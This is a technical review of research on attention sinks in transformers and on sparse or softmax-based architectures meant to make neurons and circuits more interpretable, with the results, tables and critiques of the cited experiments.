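If four tokens all score −5, their weights now sum to only about 0.03, so the head can output almost nothing without a sink. The model still depended on the first tokens, even more than the ordinary model did, though it should have had little use for them. This was a single run of a small model, but it suggests that giving heads another way to output almost nothing isn't always enough to stop sinks from forming.

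### Letting the weights sum to less than one

*Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) compared several alternatives in models with 340 million parameters, each trained for 10,000 steps. A head counted as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average.

| Type of attention | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% |
| Rectified softmax | 25.6% |
| Softmax with an added 1 | 16.4% |
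| Softmax with a learned extra term | 8.8% |
| Gated attention | 2.0% |
| Softpick | 0.0% |

Rectified softmax is a useful control because it gives tokens with negative scores a weight of exactly zero, but the remaining weights still sum to one. A head can therefore exclude irrelevant tokens, but not all tokens. Most of the sinks remained, which suggests that they come from the requirement that weights sum to one rather than from an inability to exclude particular tokens.

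*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this with a different function, the sigmoid. A sigmoid maps each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores, so the weights have no fixed total. Models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention formed no sinks. According to Zuhri and colleagues, restoring the normalization brought the sinks back.

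Zuhri and colleagues' own function, softpick, also allows a total below one:

$$\mathrm{softpick}(x)_j = \frac{\max(0,\; e^{x_j}-1)}{\sum_m |e^{x_m}-1|}$$

Softpick gives tokens with negative scores no weight but still counts them in the denominator. When every score is negative, the head outputs exactly zero. In full training runs, softpick eliminated sinks at both sizes tested, 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters. It also reduced the largest activation in the smaller model from 240 to 36, which makes it easier to store the model's numbers at low precision.

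Softpick confirmed the explanation of sinks, but the larger softpick model was clearly worse than its softmax counterpart. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 43.5%, compared with 49.4% for softmax. The smaller softpick model performed about as well as its counterpart. Zuhri and colleagues suspect two causes. One is that some heads stay switched off. At the end of training, 21% of heads were off in the larger model and 9% in the smaller one. The other is that irrelevant tokens dilute the weight on the relevant one. If one token scores 3 and a hundred others score −5, softmax gives the first 97% of the weight, but softpick gives it only 16%.

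### The extra term in gpt-oss

OpenAI used a milder change in its open-weight models of August 2025. Each head has a learned number $s$ in the denominator:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{e^{s}+\sum_m e^{x_m}}$$

With $s = 5$ and four tokens that score 0, the extra term takes 97% of the weight. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards this share and doesn't rescale the rest. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the purpose is to let a head attend to no tokens, and cites the work on sinks and Miller's formula. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also has a learned number of this kind in each head.

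The explanation of attention sinks led to a change that developers put into released models. But the model card has no comparison with a version without it, so it doesn't show how much the change helped.

The extra term did not remove sinks from gpt-oss either. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found them in the 20-billion-parameter model, mainly in the layers that can attend to the whole text. The paper suggests that the model may keep using the first token to add the same vector to a head's output every time. A sink token can do this because it has a value vector. The extra term has none, so it can only reduce the output. If so, "a head with nothing to retrieve" only partly explains sinks.

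### Gated attention

Another way to switch off a head is to leave softmax alone and multiply the head's output by a number near zero. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this at Alibaba. For a head's output $Y$ and the current token's vector $x$, the gated output is

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(xW)$$

where $W$ is learned and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid.

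They trained models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. The table shows perplexity and the average share of attention that went to the first token.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for every number in a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
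| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values, before attention | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Gate that can't go below one half | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| Gate that ignores the current token | 36.4% | 5.917 |

The account of sinks predicts this pattern well. The sink nearly disappeared when each head could close its gate for a particular token. It stayed almost unchanged when gates couldn't go below one half, and remained large when they couldn't respond to the current token. However, the design didn't come from this account. Qiu and colleagues were comparing many kinds of gate, which have a long history in neural networks, and formed their hypothesis about sinks after noticing that the best gates were usually almost closed.

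Extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement in perplexity. The best gate added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for more attention heads reduced perplexity only to 5.953. A version with one gate per head adds only 1.6 million. The best gate also raised the score on the MMLU exam from 58.8% to 60.8%.

It is much less clear that removing the sink caused these gains. The gate that couldn't go below one half left the sink in place and still produced almost half of the improvement in perplexity. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size, without a gate, produced about two-thirds of it. Qiu and colleagues explain that a head's value matrix and output matrix act together like a single matrix, and that inserting a nonlinear step between them lets the head compute more. The nonlinear step would help whether or not the model had sinks.

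Removing sinks may matter more for long texts. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, the gated and ordinary models scored about the same at 32,000 tokens, the longest length they were trained on. Qiu and colleagues then stretched the models' position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. They suggest that the ordinary model's sinks depend on the original position encoding and stop working properly when it changes, but they don't test this separately from the gate's other effects.

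### Registers in image models

Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, develop something similar to sinks. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of patches in the model DINOv2 had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers were mostly in plain background areas.

A linear probe could identify an ordinary patch's position in the image 42% of the time, but an outlier's only 23% of the time. But on a dataset of aircraft images, a probe given a single outlier identified the type of aircraft 79% of the time, compared with 17% for a single ordinary patch. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was discarding information about dull patches and using the space to store information about the whole image.

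They predicted that the outliers would disappear if the model had blank tokens, which they called registers, to use instead. They trained three kinds of image model with and without registers. The outliers disappeared from all three, and in DINOv2 a single register was enough to remove the visible artifacts. DINOv2's score for labelling the regions of an image rose from 46.6 to 47.9. Its score for finding objects without supervision rose from 35.3 to 55.4, but another model, OpenCLIP, fell from 38.8 to 37.1 on the same test.

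This prediction succeeded, but it doesn't establish what the registers are for. A blank token could equally well be an off switch for heads with nothing to retrieve, which would also free the background patches. The evidence for storage comes from the probes, which show only that the information is there. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets closer to the mechanism by finding the neurons that create the outliers and editing their activations, which imitates registers without retraining. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent research arguing that sinks in language models, too, carry global information that affects what the model writes.

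### Sinks as protection against mixing

Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they limit how much information tokens exchange. Attention adds a weighted average of other tokens' values to each token, and too much of this mixing makes the tokens hard to tell apart. Suppose each layer moved every token 10% of the way towards the average of all tokens. After 80 layers, only 0.02% of the original differences would remain, compared with 20% if each layer moved them 2% of the way. This exaggerates the problem, because real transformers have other parts that keep tokens distinct, but it shows why a deep model might work better if most heads do very little.

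More precisely, they prove a bound on how much a small change to token $i$ can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}$$

Each path is a route that information can take from $i$ to $j$ through the layers. It contributes the product of the attention weights along it, with each weight summed over heads and adjusted for the residual stream. $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. A sink takes weight away from the paths between ordinary tokens. Larger models and longer texts have more paths, so Barbero and colleagues predicted that both would lead to stronger sinks.

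They first changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread. It spread much further when they removed the marker at the start of the text. But removing a token that a model relies on can damage the model in many ways. In one small model they trained with a fixed starting marker, removing the marker raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The effect may therefore have spread further because the model was broken.

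The experiment on text length is better, because it used separately trained models, each with about 120 million parameters and the same number of training tokens. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the texts got longer. The models' losses were similar.

To see the effect of size, they compared three Llama 3.1 models. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In Zuhri and colleagues' softmax models, the share fell with size, from 63% at 340 million parameters to 15% at 1.8 billion, using a threshold of 30%. The two sets of models differ in training and many other ways, but size alone evidently doesn't determine how common sinks are.

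### Which results separate the two accounts

The accounts are partly compatible, since one explains why a head needs a sink to do nothing and the other explains why so many heads do nothing. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe sinks as a way to do approximately nothing. The accounts still differ on whether a sink is just a side effect of softmax or does something the model needs.

Most of the changes to attention fit both accounts. Dropping the first tokens forces heads to attend to irrelevant ones, which also increases mixing. Softpick and gates let a head output nothing, which also prevents mixing, so both accounts predict that sinks will disappear. The rectified softmax result also fits both, because a head whose weights must sum to one still has to mix in something.

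The experiment on text length supports the mixing account. If sinks formed only because heads sometimes have nothing to retrieve, the models trained on 128-token texts should have had them too, since a head can easily have nothing to retrieve in a text that short.

Gated attention counts against a stronger claim by Barbero and colleagues, that sinks are necessary for learning to use long texts effectively. The gated models had almost no sinks and handled long texts better. But their gates may limit mixing in place of sinks, so the explanation that sinks limit mixing could still be right.

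Repeating the "greatest" and "best" experiment in a gated model would help to settle this. The model learned to work without sinks, so researchers wouldn't have to remove one it depends on. If the effect of swapping the words spread no further than in an ordinary model with its sink intact, the gates would appear to limit mixing in place of the sink. If it spread much further and the model still performed well, limiting mixing probably wasn't essential.

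Softpick's poor results at 1.8 billion parameters don't clearly show that sinks are necessary. Too much mixing is unlikely to have caused them, because many of the model's heads were permanently off, and a head that is off mixes nothing.

### Retesting the changes at a larger scale

Developers have proposed far more changes to transformers than they have adopted. In May 2026, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent tested 19 of these changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens, with the same settings, and compared their average accuracy on 12 standard tests.

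Two training runs of the same design give slightly different scores, because each starts from different random weights. To measure this, the researchers trained the unmodified model three times and got 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. The mean is 48.29% and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.21 points. They call this variation the noise floor, and express each modification's score $x$ as

$$z = \frac{x - 48.29}{0.21}$$

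The researchers think any gain below about half a percentage point could be luck. Of the 19 modifications, seven scored within two standard deviations of the baseline, six scored above that range and six below it. After the researchers corrected for making 19 comparisons, only two improvements remained significant. One was a change to how layers rescale their activations, and models with that change failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

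The other was softpick, at 49.22% ($z = 4.47$). Two more runs gave 49.05% and 49.31%, so even the worst softpick run beat the best baseline run. However, three baseline runs are very few to estimate a standard deviation from. A test that allows for this, using all six runs, gives $p = 0.0053$, and correcting for 19 comparisons raises it to about 0.10. The result is promising but less certain than the $z$ score suggests.

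It also concerns a different function from the original softpick. Zhao and colleagues used

$$\max\left(0,\; \mathrm{softmax}(x)_j - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. With weights of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, this subtracts 25 points from each and leaves 45%, 0, 0 and 0. With a thousand tokens it subtracts only 0.1 points, so a sink with 98% of the weight would keep nearly all of it. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure sinks, so it isn't clear that their version removes them. Nor does its success show that the original softpick's problems at 1.8 billion parameters have gone away.

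With sigmoid attention, the model's validation loss, measured on held-out text, was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average score was 32.2%, close to what guessing would give on these mostly multiple-choice tests. Its LAMBADA score fell from 42% to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that loss is an unreliable guide to changes of this kind. They attribute the failure on LAMBADA to heads that can't concentrate on one token, because sigmoid attention doesn't force the weights to sum to one.

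Their formula suggests a simpler reason. They divided each sigmoid by the length of the sequence, so in a 1,024-token text no token could get more than 0.1% of the weight. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, instead subtract $\log n$ from the score before applying the sigmoid:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{e^{x_j}+n}$$

A token with a score of 10 in a thousand-token text then gets a weight of 0.96. Ramapuram and colleagues found that sigmoid attention matched softmax on language, images and speech when they kept the initial outputs from being too large. The retest therefore provides little evidence about their version.

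Dividing by the length might also explain why the loss looked fine. The training and validation texts were all 1,024 tokens long, while test questions are usually shorter. If the software divides by the length of each question, a 100-token question would make the weights about ten times as large as in training. Running the tests with the divisor fixed at 1,024 would check this.

The retest included gated attention only together with another change, which rescales queries and keys before comparing them. The combination scored 48.55%, compared with 48.82% for the rescaling alone, a difference well within the noise. This is weak evidence against the gate, since Qiu and colleagues used larger models and at least 17 times as much training text. Still, a developer training a small model shouldn't count on the gains they reported.

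At 3 billion parameters, softpick scored 0.95 points above the baseline, and all seven promising modifications that the researchers retrained beat the baseline. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all seven comparisons used the same baseline run, and if that run scored low by chance, every modification would seem to help.

The noise floor matters more for claims that a change improves a model than for claims about sinks. A fall from 47% to 5% in attention to the first token is far too large to be luck, but luck could explain a gain of half a point in accuracy, such as DINOv2's rise from 84.3% to 84.8% on ImageNet with registers. Tencent's figure of 0.21 points applies only to its own models and its average of 12 tests, so researchers using other tests need to repeat their own baseline runs. Qiu and colleagues' improvements in perplexity are more convincing than a single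 comparison because they recurred across several model shapes and training lengths.

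## Architectures meant to give each neuron one meaning

Most changes to attention were meant to make models work better, but a few researchers have changed other parts of the transformer to make models easier to understand. They aim to reduce superposition, in which several concepts share the same neurons.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and needs to represent cats, cars and music. It could represent cats as (1, 0), cars as (0, 1) and music as (1, 1). The first neuron then responds to cats and to music, which have nothing to do with each other. Later neurons can still separate the concepts:

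$$\text{cats} = \max(0,\, n_1 - n_2), \quad \text{cars} = \max(0,\, n_2 - n_1), \quad \text{music} = \max(0,\, n_1 + n_2 - 1)$$

This goes wrong when cats and cars appear together, because the activations are then (1, 1) and look like music. But if each appears independently in 1% of texts, they appear together in only one text in 10,000, so the network can represent a third concept with only rare mistakes.

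The superposition hypothesis is that real networks do this on a large scale, and that this is why so many of their neurons respond to unrelated things. If so, discouraging overlap should make neurons easier to interpret, but it should also make the network worse at its task, since the overlap was useful.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested this at Anthropic by changing the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. The usual function, GeLU, is roughly $x_i\,\sigma(1.7x_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and it treats each neuron separately. They replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

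$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Active neurons now reduce each other's outputs. In a layer of two, (4, 0) becomes about (3.9, 0), while (4, 4) becomes (2, 2), so a concept with its own neuron keeps nearly all its strength and one spread evenly over both loses half.

In preliminary experiments, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Both results fit the hypothesis. People training large models would be unlikely to accept that loss in performance, so the researchers added a LayerNorm after the new function, which subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. This removed almost all of the loss. At every size up to about 50 billion parameters, the new models performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

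To measure interpretability, three of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked it as interpretable if one rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from the model with the change and 60 from the model without it.

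In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. A gap that large at four sizes is very unlikely to be luck. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a gap that chance could easily produce with 60 neurons per model. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts, which a rater can't recognise in two minutes.

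They also rated a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the usual nonlinear function. It scored about halfway between the other two models, so the extra LayerNorm may account for part of the improvement.

### What the normalization let through

LayerNorm gives the same result if every number in its input is multiplied by the same amount, so it can remove the new function's penalty for spreading a concept over two neurons. For example, in a layer of four neurons, the new function turns (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (2, 2, 0, 0), but LayerNorm turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1).

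Neurons still compete to some extent, because LayerNorm can't undo the gap between a strong output and a weak one. If one neuron has an input of 8 and another an input of 4, the new function makes the first output about 109 times the second, and that ratio survives LayerNorm. So a concept with its own neuron overwhelms the fainter concepts spread across other neurons when it is present, but LayerNorm can bring them back to full strength when it is absent.

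Elhage and colleagues looked for this by comparing activations before and after the LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The evidence is only informal, because the researcher knew which examples were which, but it is what we would expect if the network were still using overlapping representations.

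The raters couldn't have noticed this, because they saw only the strongest activations, taken from before the LayerNorm. The change could raise their scores by moving a neuron's other meanings into its weak activations, even if the network had just as much overlap overall. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the measure, especially for experiments that try to improve it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used sparse autoencoders instead, and examined a feature's weak activations as well as its strong ones.

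The experiment is more convincing as evidence for superposition than as a way to remove it. Performance fell when the architecture discouraged overlap and recovered when LayerNorm made overlap easier again. But the researchers originally added the LayerNorm to help with training, so part of the recovery may have come from better training. Comparing the losses of ordinary models with and without the extra LayerNorm would help separate the two effects.

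### Setting most weights to zero

A neuron that reads "cats" from the overlapping code above needs two nonzero weights, one for $n_1$ and one for $n_2$. It would need only one if cats had their own neuron. Limiting the number of nonzero weights is therefore another way to discourage overlap.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also made the models wider to leave more room for concepts to have their own neurons.

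They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing a single or double quote mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer, using mean ablation on everything outside the circuit. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense (ordinary) model with the same training loss. When they removed the circuit and kept everything else, the model did much worse on the task.

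A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Much of this is because graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers far faster than scattered ones. At a fixed size, sparser models are less capable. Larger sparse models are more capable and have smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still list this as a problem in their November 2026 survey.

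### Closing quotes and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has only 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quote mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second's as a value. Its query is nearly constant, so at the end of the string the head attends to the opening quote, copies its type, and makes the matching closing quote more likely.

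A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text, so it computes an average:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j$$

Here $b_j$ is 1 if token $j$ is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of tokens so far. A later head uses $d$ as the nesting depth and leads the model to predict two closing brackets only if $d$ exceeds a threshold set by an attention sink.

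Averaging is an unreliable way to count opening brackets, because two among 40 tokens give the same $d = 0.05$ as one among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close only one bracket at the end of a long nested list. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list would make the model close two. Both predictions were correct. The failure on long lists occurred in the whole model, not just in the extracted circuit, and similar dense models made the same mistake.

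The failure on long lists is more informative than the failure on stray brackets, because it supports the idea that the model averages rather than counts. A model that kept a running total could also be fooled by stray brackets, but adding more numbers to a list shouldn't affect its total. A model might also do badly on long lists for some unrelated reason, but here the errors closely tracked the strength of the depth signal, as the explanation implies. One would expect the same weakness in the bracket checker that Redwood Research scrubbed, if it too relied on a proportion.

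Gao and colleagues used this explanation to break the model but didn't try to repair it. They did use the quote explanation to change a dense model's behaviour. They trained a sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations from one to the other. They then changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat `return True` as `while True`, had a weaker effect. A natural baseline that doesn't require a sparse model would be to take the difference between the dense model's own activations on the two prompts.

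### Circuits that fail scrubbing

Gao and colleagues state that their circuits "are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". As a rough test of whether activations with the same supposed meaning were interchangeable, they allowed each part of a circuit only two values, one for "on" and one for "off". Some circuits still worked, but others didn't. The bracket circuit, for example, needs different activation strengths for different nesting depths.

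The way scrubbing treats irrelevant activations also made it a much harder test to pass than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues think mean ablation is a reasonable substitute but agree that full confidence would need some form of scrubbing.

The bracket explanation is incomplete, but it correctly predicted which inputs would make the model fail. The prediction about long lists depended only on the claim that the model averages over the text. Similarly, a simple account of induction heads did poorly under causal scrubbing but still led to a successful architectural change.

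*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) found a more serious problem with the search for circuits. Drori trained small models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit that would perform an absurd task, continuing "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about Leo with "is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons and similar units) that was more than 95% accurate. A sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

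The search can evidently produce a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, by deleting selected parts of the model. In another test, Drori's model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The two names had opposite genders in every example used for the search, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The search often found circuits that used only this shortcut. When both names had the same gender, these circuits were almost always wrong, while the whole model was right 81% of the time.

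Normalization can make these circuits misleadingly small, a problem similar to the one it caused for softmax linear units. Deleting most of a network makes its activations smaller, and the final normalization scales up whatever remains. A few parts can then do what originally took many. When Drori fixed the normalization at the original model's scale, the circuits had to be much larger. The change made them generalize better in one model but worse in another.

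Drori replaced deleted activations with zeros because that gave smaller circuits, but thinks averages might have been more faithful. The results therefore don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. They illustrate why it matters to test predictions on the whole model, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists, since a circuit that existed only after pruning wouldn't be expected to predict the whole model's mistakes.

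### Other tests of sparsity

The number of connections can also mislead. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image models and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes. The circuits had about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, but only because weights had been removed throughout the model. They contained slightly more nodes than the dense model's circuits. Some of the sixteenfold reduction that Gao and colleagues found could likewise come from having fewer weights overall. Drori's replication eases this concern because it counted nodes. Zhang also pruned models after training, whereas Gao and colleagues trained theirs under the sparsity constraint.

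In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single weights rather than circuits. They set one nonzero weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. On new text, they restored the weight only where the program marked it as important. The program passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight only in the rest of the text recovered at most 25%, and the program marked no more than half the text.

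| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | general text | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share the same architecture and training text. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable description, but most of the surviving weights still have none.

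*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits activations instead of weights. Each MLP layer in the main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can affect the output at any position. A language model described each neuron from its strongest examples, then used the description to guess whether the neuron was active on other examples. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 67% for a dense model of the same width. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The same-width comparison shows that the improvement didn't come just from having more neurons. But the test again favoured strong activations, and the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss.

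They then ran the superposition experiment in reverse. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. It did so fairly accurately, but neurons with mixed meanings reappeared. A typical neuron in the smaller layer drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, and one combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. The superposition hypothesis directly predicts this result, and the researchers knew which concepts had been combined. Softmax linear units had provided only indirect evidence for the hypothesis. However, the model was tiny and was trained only on children's stories.

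Making a network sparse may not be necessary for finding small circuits. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained model and approximates its weight matrices as products of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$. On models of up to 27 billion parameters, this gave circuits with fewer connections than other replacement methods of equal accuracy. Both approaches avoid training a model with hundreds of times more compute, but they don't make the original neurons easier to interpret.

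Sparsity can also improve performance if the hardware doesn't have to process the inactive parts. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) replaced each MLP layer with a large pool of very simple neurons and used little computation to select a few for each token. With the same total computation, these models predicted text better than ordinary transformers. In a small model trained on children's stories, the neurons selected for "dog" were similar to those selected for other animals. This finding is about groups of neurons, and a group can have a clear role even if each neuron in it has several.
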